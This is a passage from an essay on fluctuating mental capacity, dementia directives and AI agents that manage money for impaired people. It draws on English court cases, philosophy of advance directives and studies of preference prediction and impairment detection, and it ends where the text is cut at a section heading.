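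Financial decisions can be one-off or ongoing. In a 2012 judgment that *Fluctuating capacity* quotes, Sir Mark Hedley contrasted making a will or a power of attorney, which is a single act, with managing one's affairs, which is continuous and can bring urgent demands without warning. Someone's lucid periods might therefore be long enough to make a will but not to run a bank account.

### One decision or hundreds?

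The difficulty became acute in the case of a widow in her sixties, known in court as CDM, who had a personality disorder and poorly controlled diabetes. She had already lost part of a leg. She sometimes accepted insulin and sometimes refused it, and she badly wanted to go home to her dogs and cat.

In 2018, Mr Justice Cohen followed the wording of the Act closely. The Official Solicitor, representing CDM, wanted the court to settle her capacity in advance so that staff would not have to assess it daily. Cohen refused because her diabetes raised many different situations, and he thought someone had to judge each one as it arose. He concluded that she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions and lacked it when she made "manifestly inappropriate" ones.

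*The headache of fluctuating capacity*, an article by barristers in Local Government Lawyer, objected that Cohen's test left staff with no usable way to tell when CDM had capacity and when she lacked it, and that it came very close to judging capacity by outcome. Refusing insulin may be merely unwise, and the Act allows unwise decisions. The test also makes her agreement less meaningful, because if she is taken to have capacity whenever she accepts insulin, nobody has checked whether she understood what she was accepting.

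That October, CDM had been vomiting for two days and her blood sugar was too high to record. An ambulance crew had left without her the day before because they judged that she had the capacity to refuse, and she got much worse overnight before going to hospital.

After the Court of Appeal sent the case back for fresh evidence, Newton (2019) had to decide in *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* whether managing diabetes was one "macro-decision" or many "micro-decisions". Alison Beck, a psychologist, argued that it was one because the choices depend on each other. Whether CDM should eat a carrot, for example, depends on what she has already eaten and what she will eat later. Beck also asked whether a person who managed the small decisions nine times out of ten should count as able to manage the disease. If CDM faced ten such decisions a day, with an independent 90% chance of getting each one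 right, she would get through only about 35% of days without a mistake.

As a compromise, the Official Solicitor proposed grouping the decisions into diet, blood testing, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment, and assessing CDM's capacity for each group separately. She would have stayed in charge of any group she could handle. Newton rejected the proposal on the evidence about her and ruled that she lacked capacity for the whole of her diabetes management. He accepted that she could sometimes make the smaller decisions, but said that once they all belonged to one decision she could not make, the issue of fluctuating capacity "simply does not arise".

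His reasoning is convincing where decisions depend on each other, as decisions about food and insulin do. He confined it to CDM and agreed that doctors should look at each cancer treatment separately. Most of Joan's bills are more like the cancer treatments, since keeping her £6 magazine has almost no bearing on which internet provider she should use.

### The longitudinal view

A few months later, Hedley applied his earlier distinction in *Cheshire West and Chester Council v PWK*. (This is not the 2014 *Cheshire West* case on deprivation of liberty, which the Supreme Court has since overruled.) PWK was a young man who might well have had capacity when relaxed, but many things made him anxious, and then he could not weigh information. The decisions concerned where he lived and his care, contacts, internet use, money and car.

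Hedley doubted whether the Act allowed a court to declare that capacity fluctuates, and he couldn't see how carers would apply such a declaration. He instead asked whether PWK could make these recurring decisions over a long period, which lawyers call the longitudinal view. This combined different moments into one assessment, unlike Newton's approach of combining different decisions. Hedley concluded that PWK could not make the decisions over that period, so carers could start from the position that he lacked capacity, even on a calm day.

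PWK kept some protection, because whoever decided for him had to consider whether and when he was likely to regain capacity. Hedley added that PWK's views should carry more weight the closer he was to capacity when the decision was made, and that every decision should be open to change. *Fluctuating capacity*, written by barristers, recommends Hedley's and Newton's approach.

### Planning for the next crisis

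Some people lose capacity only in a crisis, and treating them as incapable all the time would be plainly wrong. In 2019, a judge tried an alternative for a man known as DN, who had capacity except during periodic "meltdowns", by making anticipatory declarations. These set out in advance what carers could lawfully do if DN lost capacity, and had no effect at other times.

Mrs Justice Theis considered anticipatory declarations in *Leicestershire County Council v P* in 2024. P had complex post-traumatic stress disorder and sometimes dissociated, losing touch with what was happening. She would leave home and come back with no memory of where she had been. According to the law firm Blake Morgan, Theis confirmed that courts can make such declarations about someone who currently has capacity, but declined to make one for P.

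Theis's main reason was that care workers would struggle to tell when P had dissociated badly enough to lose capacity. A declaration would not help, because they would have to make the same assessment anyway. Section 5 of the Act already gives legal protection to carers who reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that their actions are in the person's best interests. P wanted a crisis plan that would let staff follow her if she left and stop her from disconnecting the internet. Theis preferred that plan, which P could help write and staff could apply with up-to-date information.

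Courts still use the declarations. In another 2024 case, *Oldham v KZ*, the court made them for a deaf man, according to a LexisNexis summary also titled *Fluctuating capacity*. But in 2025 another judge refused to make them for AW, an autistic 18-year-old. An expert thought that her crises were predictable and that trained staff could apply clear criteria, but the judge found the evidence too unclear for that. Commenting on the case in *Mental Capacity Report*, Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2025) explain that "reasonable belief" in law means "we do not expect perfection, but a coherent explanation".

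### When good decisions depend on constant support

The judge who had made the declarations for DN chose differently in a 2025 case about a 31-year-old woman with a mild intellectual disability, who asked the court to call her Stitch. Cobb (2025), in *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, recounts that he had found her able to make most decisions in June 2023, when she lived under a restrictive support plan. Once the restrictions ended, her decisions went badly wrong, and within weeks social workers were assessing her again.

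Stitch's lawyer proposed declaring that she had the capacity to choose her home and care provided that a compulsory support plan was always in place. Cobb refused. He thought this went beyond the help the Act requires, because decisions that depend on a compulsory framework of restrictions lack the necessary autonomy. He took the longitudinal view and found, "with reservations", that she lacked capacity for these decisions. Working from anticipatory declarations would have burdened staff too much because her difficulties were unpredictable. He told staff to give great weight to her views whenever she expressed them clearly.

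### The good days

Under the longitudinal view, people can lose decisions that they are sometimes able to make. Suppose Joan can weigh up a household bill on five mornings out of seven. If a court finds that she lacks capacity for household bills, she loses the decision on all seven. On the five good mornings, someone else may overrule her even though she can decide for herself like any other adult. Giving "great weight" to her opinion softens this, but a person who has capacity is entitled to make the final decision.

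Carers can reasonably reply that a care worker who has to reassess a resident before every meal, visit and phone call will do it badly or stop doing it. Changing the capacity finding from hour to hour also confuses everyone, as it did with CDM. *Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (Scott and Ruck Keene, 2021) describes the two mistakes that can follow. Staff may accept a refusal from someone who lacks capacity, who then comes to serious harm or dies, or they may override someone who has capacity and violate their rights. A longitudinal finding mostly prevents the first mistake but leads to more of the second.

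The lower the stakes, the weaker the case for taking decisions away from people on days when they have capacity. CDM may die if she refuses insulin treatment on a bad day, whereas Joan loses some money if she picks the wrong internet tariff and can usually switch again.

The most recent ruling, by Poole, moves in the same direction. It concerned BC, a woman in her early thirties with autism and complex post-traumatic stress disorder. She understood decisions about sex well, but said she sometimes froze during it and would then lose capacity. The longitudinal view did not suit such one-off decisions, and because sex is private, carers could not apply an anticipatory declaration. No one may consent to sex on another person's behalf, so finding that she lacked capacity would have ruled out any sex life for her. Poole held that she had capacity, because a risk of losing it temporarily is not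 enough to displace the presumption of capacity.

Poole warned against too broad a finding of incapacity about BC's contact with other people. He found that she lacked capacity only for contact that might put her at risk of abuse, so she could still decide to go into a shop and buy something. He also asked for a reassessment in six months. A court could similarly limit a finding about Joan, so that it covered new contracts and large transfers but not her magazine.

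### Binding oneself in advance

People with bipolar disorder often know from experience what they do when they become manic. While well, some write a self-binding directive, a document asking for treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it at the time. The person chooses the terms, unlike in the court declarations.

These directives have had legal force in the Netherlands since 2008. The person writes one with their clinician, listing the signs that should trigger it, such as several nights without sleep followed by heavy spending. An independent clinician confirms that the person has capacity when they sign. If the signs appear, a psychiatrist examines the person and a judge has to authorise the treatment, so the family can't start treatment alone. English law has no equivalent, although anyone making a best-interests decision must consider what the person wrote while they had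 capacity.

In a study published in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder who took a UK online survey, and found that 82% supported self-binding directives. Most supporters explained that illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% rejected the idea, some because they considered their thinking when unwell valid too. The survey probably attracted people with strong views, and approving of a directive in principle is easier than living under one.

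Trials have tested a weaker tool, the crisis plan, which records a person's preferences but doesn't bind anyone. In a 2004 English trial of 160 people by Claire Henderson and colleagues, 13% of those with a plan later underwent compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of those without. A larger English trial of 569 people, published by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues in 2013, found almost no difference (18% with a plan and 20% without). In a French trial of 394 patients published in 2022, some were offered help writing a plan from people who had themselves experienced mental illness. Of those offered help, 27% were later compulsorily admitted, compared with 40% of the others.

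The results may be mixed because clinical teams in the larger English trial often did not follow the intended planning process. Participants had various severe mental illnesses, not only bipolar disorder. The plans also left people free to change their minds, so the trials provide little evidence on whether binding plans work.

A more basic problem with self-binding is that a person who still has capacity can change their mind, so somebody has to establish that they have lost capacity before the directive can override them. Care workers found this same assessment very hard with P. It also takes time, and someone in a manic episode can spend their savings in an evening.

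One alternative is a restriction that applies whatever state the person is in. GAMSTOP, a British scheme, lets people block themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. Nobody has to decide whether they are ill when they try to log in. Someone with bipolar disorder could similarly tell an agent to hold any purchase over £500 for two days, though this would also restrict them when they are well.

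At the start of his shift, Marek might tell the agent never to delete a backup. That instruction would bind him in the same way if his employer required a rested colleague to approve any exception.

### Joan's bad week

Suppose a urinary infection leaves Joan confused from the evening of the 9th, the day her agent notices the higher internet bill. Four matters come up before she recovers.

| What comes up | What the agent does | What makes this acceptable |
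|---|---|---|
| A cheaper electricity offer, open until the end of the month | Postpones the question | Waiting loses nothing |
| Her ten usual payments | Pays them and lists them for her later | A standing rule she set when well |
| The internet bill, £9 higher and due on the 14th | Pays one month, then asks again | She can still switch afterwards |
| Joan asks it to send £5,000 to someone new | Holds the payment and contacts her daughter | Joan decided on this in advance |

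Postponing the decision works only if Joan is able to make it on at least one of the four mornings before the 14th. If she could decide on 60% of mornings and each morning were independent, the chance of that would be about 97%. But during an infection, one confused morning makes another likely the next day, so the real chance could be far lower. The agent should have a fallback ready instead of relying on the 60% average.

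Joan can benefit from Hedley's distinction by setting a standing rule. She may be unable to manage her bills every day of the month, but choosing a rule is a single act, like making a power of attorney, and she can do it on a clear morning. For example, she could tell the agent to pay any usual bill that has risen by less than £5 and to ask her about the rest. The rule will not cover situations she did not foresee, so the agent should occasionally read it back to her and ask whether she still wants it.

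Deciding in advance suits unlikely but foreseeable events. While she is well, the agent can ask, "If you are ill and want to send a lot of money to someone new, shall I check with your daughter first?" Like the hold on purchases, this check works best if it applies to every large payment to someone new, because the agent doesn't have to diagnose delirium before it protects her.

It is unclear whether these standing instructions to software would remain legally valid through a week of delirium. An ordinary power of attorney stops working when the person who gave it loses capacity, which is why Joan's daughter needs a lasting one. Section 5 would not provide a legal basis for the instructions, since it covers care and treatment rather than general control of someone's money. Joan could reduce the doubt by having her daughter, as her attorney, agree to the same rules.

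Asking again is the easiest tool to misuse. If the agent accepts Joan's answer when it agrees with her and asks again when it doesn't, it applies the test that Cohen's critics objected to in 2018. If she answers in the evening while confused, the agent should ask again later, regardless of whether she said "yes" or "no". The exception is an instruction to stop, which the agent should follow at once. Once she has answered on a morning when she is thinking clearly, the agent should not ask again until something relevant changes.

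### A helper that is always there

The argument about carers' workload is weaker for software. An agent can bring each bill to Joan separately, try again the next morning and record what she understood, all with almost no extra effort. For small, separate decisions that can wait a few days, the agent may therefore be able to follow the time-specific rule that care staff found unworkable. A blanket finding that Joan can't manage household bills would be harder to defend if she had such an agent.

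But software does little to address the courts' other reasons for taking the longitudinal view. Beck could not list reliable signs that CDM had lost control of her emotions, and she warned that CDM might seem calm when she hadn't regained it. An agent that sees only Joan's typed replies has less evidence than a psychologist in the same room. Even with constant attention, CDM's meals and insulin would still have depended on each other.

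Frequent checks can also make matters worse. The experts in CDM's case thought that merely discussing her diabetes might upset her enough to impair her capacity, and that she would be calmest with a clear routine and not too many decisions. This was an opinion about one woman, not a general finding, but it is a direct reason to ask some people less often. After years of assessments, Stitch had learned to use words such as "risk" and "vulnerability" in the right places, and Cobb concluded that this misled people about how much she understood. If Joan's agent asks her the same question about her pendant every month, she may learn the answer without being able to use it. The agent should vary its questions and occasionally ask what she would do if the pendant stopped working.

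Stitch's case also bears on who controls the agent. If Joan chose it and can switch it off, its reminders and explanations help her make her own decisions. If her daughter installed it, locked the settings and let it block any choice that looked unwise, Joan might appear to decide well every day, but only as Stitch did under her support plan.

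## Which wishes count when dementia has changed them?

Dementia can change what a person wants, and philosophers disagree about whether the earlier or the later wishes should take priority, especially when the person is refusing life-saving treatment. In small matters, such as giving money to a new friend, most of their arguments support following the person's current wishes, even if an agent has years of evidence that the person once wanted something else. Someone who comes out of delirium or mania can say which wishes were really theirs, but a person with advanced dementia won't recover, so an agent can't settle the question by waiting.

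### Margo

In 1991, a doctor named Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he had met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known (quoted in Carter, 2022, *Advance Directives*).

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin later imagined that Margo, while she was well, had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. In this scenario, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Her doctors must either let a cheerful woman die or ignore her directive.

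Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, discusses a Dutch woman he calls Mrs Cornel, who wrote a directive requesting euthanasia in 2012, when doctors diagnosed her with early Alzheimer's disease, and updated it three years later. A doctor ended her life in 2016, after putting a sedative in her coffee without telling her. In 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court held that doctors may sometimes act on such a directive when the patient can no longer confirm it.

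### Dworkin's argument for the directive

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, begins by asking why anyone should respect a bad decision. A common answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the whole reason, neither Margo's present wishes nor her directive would count for much, because she can't judge her interests now and was guessing about an unfamiliar condition when she signed. But we also let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy protects something other than welfare. His argument then runs as follows:

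1. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives around their own values.
2. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to do this. Other people must still act in her best interests, but her present choices have no further claim to obedience.
3. When she signed the directive she did have the ability, and how her life ends is part of its shape.
4. Her decision therefore stands, unless she changed her mind while she was still capable.

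Dworkin calls this authority of past decisions "precedent autonomy", and defends it with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused blood transfusions. An accident leaves the man deranged, and he begs for one. The doctors know that if they give him blood, he will recover and be appalled. Dworkin argues that they should refuse, because a deranged man can't cancel his earlier decision. If the man begs with a clear head, they should give him the blood, even if they are sure that he will regret it the next day. So expected regret can't be what decides the first case.

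Dworkin's example does not fully support his conclusion. The man recovers in both versions, so the comparison shows only that derangement matters when someone will later return to their old values. Margo will never return to hers, so Dworkin has to assume that her directive would bind her just as firmly even though she will never recover and regret that it was broken.

In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin argued that following the directive is also better for Margo herself. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates critical interests with a sailor who loves his wooden boat. Preserving the boat for his sake makes sense even after he has died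 and can no longer enjoy it. Similarly, Margo could still have an interest in not ending her life with dementia even after she has forgotten it, and Dworkin ranks that interest above her pleasure in painting.

He admits that his position has "austere consequences", because it would mean refusing treatment to a patient who pleads for it. We might be unable to refuse, and he accepts that there may be good reasons not to, but he insists that treating the patient would violate their autonomy.

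English law comes fairly close to this position on refusals of treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a valid advance decision binds doctors, although a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. An advance decision stops being valid if the person has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it. The Act doesn't specify whether this includes things done after losing capacity, which is the question Margo's contentment raises.

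Dworkin's theory also lets an agent act on someone's past wishes only if that person actually made a decision with the present circumstances in mind. An agent couldn't refuse treatment for someone just because refusing would fit their former habits, since autonomy lets people construct their own lives rather than have others make them consistent. Someone like Joan today, with mild dementia and choices that are still reasonably stable and in character, keeps the right to decide.

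For people who are lucid only now and then, his view conflicts with English law, which tests capacity at the time of each decision. He thinks it is a mistake to say that such a patient has autonomy "periodically", because shaping a life requires a lasting capacity. If Joan's good mornings became rare and she wanted something different on each of them, he would no longer treat her as entitled to insist on any of those wishes.

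### Dresser's objections

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks doctors should focus on the patient's current interests. Her 1986 article *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* argues that a capable person's view of a life worth living reflects their abilities and activities at the time. People often revise that view after an illness or injury. A capable person can then change their instructions, but someone with dementia can't, so the old instructions may go against their current interests. Following Margo's directive would take away a life she enjoys and give her nothing in return, because she can no longer value having made the choice.

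Following Margo's directive would harm her, even if she is also the person it benefits. Her case therefore differs from that of the sailor's boat, which Dworkin would offer in reply. The boat has no interests of its own, so preserving it for the dead sailor's sake harms nobody.

A further objection concerns prediction. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, cites research on "affective forecasting", which finds that people often overestimate how badly illness and injury will affect their well-being. Many people also live for years after a diagnosis of dementia and adapt to it better than they expected. Dale, in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, replies that we make decisions without knowing the outcome all the time, and that Margo may have cared more about the character of her life than about how pleasant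 it would be. (He writes as though Margo had really signed the directive.)

Which of them is right depends on why she signed. If she wrote "I would be miserable", she made a prediction that Firlik's visits proved wrong. But her happiness isn't evidence against a reason like "I don't want my grandchildren to remember me like that".

Dresser's most radical objection is that the woman who signed may no longer exist. She draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that someone remains the same person over time through links between their memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and that these links can be stronger or weaker. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He tells her to regard the man who asks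 as someone else. Dresser takes seriously the possibility that dementia turns someone into a different person. On this view, if few links remain between Margo before dementia and Margo with it, the earlier Margo has no more right than a stranger to decide whether the later one lives.

Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if identity didn't survive dementia, though he believes it does. The replacement theory also implies that the later Margo doesn't own Margo's house and isn't the mother of her children, which hardly anyone accepts. Dale points out that infants change enormously as they grow up, and we still regard them as the same people. And replacement would not necessarily free the later Margo from the directive. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1990 that if dementia leaves a being who is no longer a person at all, the earlier person has something like a property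 right over what happens to it, as people do over their own corpses. That is a startling claim about someone who paints every day. Dresser doesn't need the identity argument, because her point about Margo's present interests holds even if Margo is the same person throughout.

### The capacity to value

Dworkin and Dresser both assume that people with advanced dementia mostly have experiences and no longer have values. Jaworska (1999) disputes this in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still consider some things important, and that this is enough to give them critical interests and a claim to respect for their autonomy.

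As Carter explains, Jaworska distinguishes valuing from merely wanting by three signs. A person who values something thinks they are right to care about it, would think less of themselves if they failed to live up to it, and wants it to happen whether or not they will experience it. None of these requires remembering one's life story or having a plan for the rest of one's life.

Jaworska divides what Dworkin calls the capacity for autonomy into two abilities, having convictions and acting on them. Alzheimer's disease often damages the second long before the first. A woman whose short-term memory has failed may still believe that helping others is good, yet have no idea how to arrange it. Dworkin would conclude that she can't run her own life. Jaworska thinks a helper should find ways to carry out the values the woman still has.

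For Margo, the outcome depends on facts that Firlik didn't record. If she paints because painting matters to her, she has a present value that requires her to stay alive. If she simply finds it soothing, the case for keeping her alive is weaker, though Jaworska has another argument for keeping such patients alive. Jaworska argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake now. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks the ability to make choices and control one's own experience deserves protection even without values behind it.

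### One question instead of two

Carter proposes deciding by what the patient would authentically prefer, instead of by autonomy and best interests. Adapting an idea from the philosopher John Christman, Carter counts a preference as authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo can't reflect in this way, so someone else has to imagine what she would prefer if she were as she is now but able to reflect. Carter thinks she would stand by her contentment and reject the directive, so she should get the antibiotics.

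Directives still count under this view. Suppose Margo had also refused resuscitation, partly to shorten a life with dementia and partly because chest compressions break ribs and seldom save frail people. The first reason no longer fits her, but nothing suggests she has stopped minding pain, so the refusal should stand. If someone refused an operation because it would probably leave them incontinent, that refusal should also stand, unless they have since had accidents that didn't seem to bother them. Carter therefore wants people to record their reasons along with their decisions.

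The imagined reflection is the test's weak point. A woman who suddenly regained the power to think about her whole life might well start worrying about its shape again. Carter replies, correctly, that the real Margo has no such worries and never will. But then imagining her reflection adds very little, and the test becomes close to a check on whether she seems happy. Happiness is good evidence that she would not want to die, but it is not a considered wish to live.

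The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil doubts that a capable person has authority over a later self who is no longer capable. One reason to share this doubt is that people's authority over their own lives normally includes the power to change their minds. Margo can't revoke her directive, so for her it works much like an order from somebody else.

In 2021, Andrew Peterson, Jason Karlawish and Emily Largent started from a more practical problem. They argued that guardianship is often wrong for people whose impairments shift over time, and that such people can remain autonomous with the right help. Their model relies on a formal agreement with a supporter, as the Texan law does. This can't help Margo decide about pneumonia, but it may prevent many smaller conflicts, because the person keeps revising their wishes with help, so nobody has to reconstruct them later.

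### Twenty-five pounds for Rita

Suppose that four years from now Joan's disease has advanced. She has made a friend, Rita, at a lunch club, and asks her agent to send Rita £25 every Friday. Rita is short of money and seems honest. The agent has ten years of Joan's emails and payments, which show that she gave to a lifeboat charity every month, never lent to friends, and once told her daughter that lending spoils friendships.

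| | Margo's antibiotics | Joan's gifts to Rita |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Withhold them, as she directed | Obey her if her choices are still stable and in character; otherwise do what is best for her |
| Dresser | Give them, because she enjoys her life | Pay, unless the gifts harm her |
| Jaworska | Give them, if she still values something she needs to be alive for | Pay, if helping Rita matters to her |
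| Carter | Give them, because she is settled and content | Pay, if the wish lasts and she would not disown it |

None of the four would reject the request because of Joan's old habit alone. Even Dworkin, who gives past wishes the most authority, would find no decision in the record about gifts to a friend during dementia. Joan's remark about lending was advice to her daughter about something else.

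The agent can look for Jaworska's signs in an ordinary conversation. It could ask Joan why she wants to help Rita, and whether she would still want Rita to have the money if Rita never thanked her. If Joan answers that people should look after each other, she has expressed a value. If she can't answer, she may still take harmless pleasure in helping Rita, and Dresser's reason for paying would remain.

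The case would change if Joan had written while she was well, "If I get confused, don't let me give money to new friends." Dworkin would follow that instruction once she had lost the general ability to run her life. Carter would look for the reason behind it. If Joan was afraid of fraud, a check on Rita might address that fear, and £25 a week would then be acceptable. If she wanted every spare pound to go to the lifeboats, the agent would have to find out whether she still cares about them.

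The size of the gift matters too. An error about Margo can't be corrected, but Joan's agent can stop the payments next Friday. That is a good reason to give Joan's present wishes more weight, whatever one thinks about the directive.

### How well can anyone predict a person's wishes?

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people never write a directive. Those who do may not have foreseen the situation they end up in. Doctors then usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, what the patient would have chosen. This can go badly wrong. Dresser describes a 1980 Massachusetts case about Earle Spring, a 78-year-old with dementia who needed dialysis and might have lived another five years with it. The court allowed the treatment to end because his wife and son believed he would have wanted that, though it had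 no clear evidence that he had ever said so. He sometimes physically resisted the treatment, but he had accepted it while apparently competent, and according to press reports he had told his nurses that he wanted to live.

In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed their preferences with them beforehand. For comparison, if 70% of patients want a certain treatment, someone who always guesses "yes" will be right 70% of the time.

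Simple rules predict patients' wishes about as well as surrogates do. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that assumed people want life-sustaining treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule and the surrogates each matched about 78% of patients' answers in the same data. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes the plan, which was to survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences and then predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from traits such as age, sex, education and religion. The obvious objection is that the predictor would treat Margo as an average of people like her.

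In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed meeting that objection with a language model trained on the patient's own material, such as emails and past decisions. They argued for building such a system but didn't test one. The best available evidence comes from outside healthcare. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use the interviews to predict each person's answers to a standard social survey. It matched 69% of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Models given only demographic details did clearly worse. Newer models may do better, but survey opinions are quite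 different from decisions about medical treatment such as dialysis.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If the patient's files contain relevant evidence, such as an email about a dying friend's treatment, relatives and doctors can read it themselves, with more context than a model's answer would preserve. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model will still give a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what similar people want. This is a persuasive argument against relying on the model's prediction, but a weaker one against using an agent to search the files. No family can read ten years of email during an emergency, but an agent could find the few messages that matter and show them to the family. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), which defends prediction,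 also makes the fair point that surrogates are often wrong and find the task very stressful.

These studies count a prediction as accurate if it matches the answer of someone who is capable and is imagining a future illness. A system with a perfect score could predict what Margo would have written in a directive, but its prediction could not establish that the directive should override her present contentment. Dworkin would not give such a prediction the authority of a directive, and allows it only as evidence of the patient's best interests.

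### What the record can do to Joan

Joan's agent will face these questions with far more information about her than any relative has. Suppose she makes 100 requests in a year, and her record would predict 90 of them. An agent that always followed the record would be right 90% of the time, but it would override her all ten times she wanted something new. Its high overall accuracy would hide the only cases in which her dementia, or a new friendship, had changed what she wants.

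The agent can also mistake its own past actions for evidence of what Joan wants. If it gives to the lifeboats every month because she always did, and she says nothing about it for four years, the file will gain 48 payments. These will look like strong evidence that she still cares, though she may not have thought about lifeboats since the first payment. The agent should mark which entries were Joan's own answers and which were its defaults, and leave out the defaults when working out what she wants.

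Always obeying the latest request can also harm Joan. Giving Rita £25 every Friday adds up to £1,300 a year. If Joan had put aside £6,000, while she was well, to pay for extra help so that she could stay in her own home, the gifts would use it up in less than five years, although no single gift would look harmful. She would have made that decision with her present situation in mind, so even on Dworkin's strict terms it would count for more than a habit. Dresser would protect the money as well, because Joan will need the help. The agent can honour both wishes by paying Rita out of Joan's spending money and leaving the reserve alone. If there isn't enough for both, it should raise the conflict with Joan and her daughter while some of the reserve is left.

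The agent should be more restrained about medical refusals. If Joan is in hospital and a doctor asks the agent what she would want, it should hand over any advance decision she signed, her reasons for it if she recorded them, and what she has said and done since, including that she looks forward to seeing Rita on Fridays. It should not combine these into one confident prediction of what Joan "would have wanted", because that would hide the conflict between her older and newer wishes, which the doctor and Joan's daughter need to see.

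## Who may judge that the overseer is impaired?

An agent can notice signs that its overseer is impaired, but a person should make any finding that takes decisions away from the overseer. No such finding should give the agent more authority. Detectors of fatigue and cognitive decline are too inaccurate to do more than prompt a closer look, and when impairment is uncommon, most of their alarms are false. The agent is also a poor judge because it may benefit from a finding that its overseer is impaired.

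### Detecting fatigue

Some of the most impressive accuracy figures are for tasks easier than detecting fatigue. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that tracks a driver's eyes, mouth and head. The system was 99.1% accurate at classifying the state of the eyes and 98.8% accurate at recognising yawns. But alert people also blink and yawn, so neither figure measures how often the system correctly identifies a tired driver.

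A harder test uses people whose data played no part in training. *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration* (Jamalifard, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 18 healthy adults. An eye tracker and a sensor that measures blood flow in the brain recorded each person before and after about half an hour of tiring visual search and mental arithmetic. The researchers trained the system on 17 people and tested it on the eighteenth, repeating this for each person. Using ten seconds of data, the system correctly identified whether the person had done the tasks yet 72.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

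That version compared each new person with a recording of them while alert. Without the comparison, accuracy fell to 66.9%. Scaling the data by group averages instead gave 80.3%, but the team doubted that this would work as well for new users. All three figures may be too high, because anything else that changed during the session, such as a stiff neck from the chin rest, could have helped the system distinguish "before" from "after".

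Marek is tired from lack of sleep, not from half an hour of arithmetic, and a detector trained on one kind of drowsiness may do badly on another. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) compared existing datasets and found that the body's signals differed significantly depending on what had made people drowsy.

His agent probably has no eye tracker anyway. It can measure how fast he responds, but response times are ambiguous. If he approves a command in two seconds, he may not have read it, or he may have seen the same command a hundred times.

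### Detecting cognitive decline

Researchers have had more success with speech. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that speech systems on average detected 80% of people with mild cognitive impairment and correctly cleared 77% of people without it.

Performance often drops on recordings from a different source. A common measure is the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen impaired person as more impaired than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 50% is no better than guessing. *WATCH-SS*, a tool that screens patients using their ordinary speech, scored 80% on a standard test set but 63% on outside recordings. The outside set was small, and the confidence interval of 43% to 83% includes 50%. *SpeechDETECT* fell from 80% to 70% on a more varied collection of short recordings. Another system, described in *Speech‐based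 digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*, scored 70% in one set of European research cohorts and 82% in a group of primary-care patients.

Typing is easier for an agent to observe, but the evidence is weaker. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a 2025 review, describes a keyboard app that followed 102 people with the disease and 24 healthy people for two weeks. The app's typing measures correlated only weakly to moderately with standard tests, including tests of cognition. *Keying Into Cognition*, published in 2026, reports more promising results. In people with mood disorders, everyday typing helped predict how fast they processed information and how well they did on tests of mental control. The predictions improved when they took account of how regular the typing was.

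It is very hard to tell from someone's spending whether they are impaired. In 2020, Lauren Nicholas and colleagues found that Americans later diagnosed with dementia were already missing more credit payments six years before diagnosis than people without dementia. But the rates were 7.7% and 7.3%, so a missed payment is almost no evidence that someone has dementia.

None of these systems measures decision-making capacity. Joan's agent already knows that she has Alzheimer's disease, so a detector that recognised it in her voice would add nothing. The agent needs to know whether she can weigh up this bill this morning, and many people with mild cognitive impairment could. Asking her what might happen to her pendant tests this more directly than analysing how she talks or types.

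### Why most alarms are false

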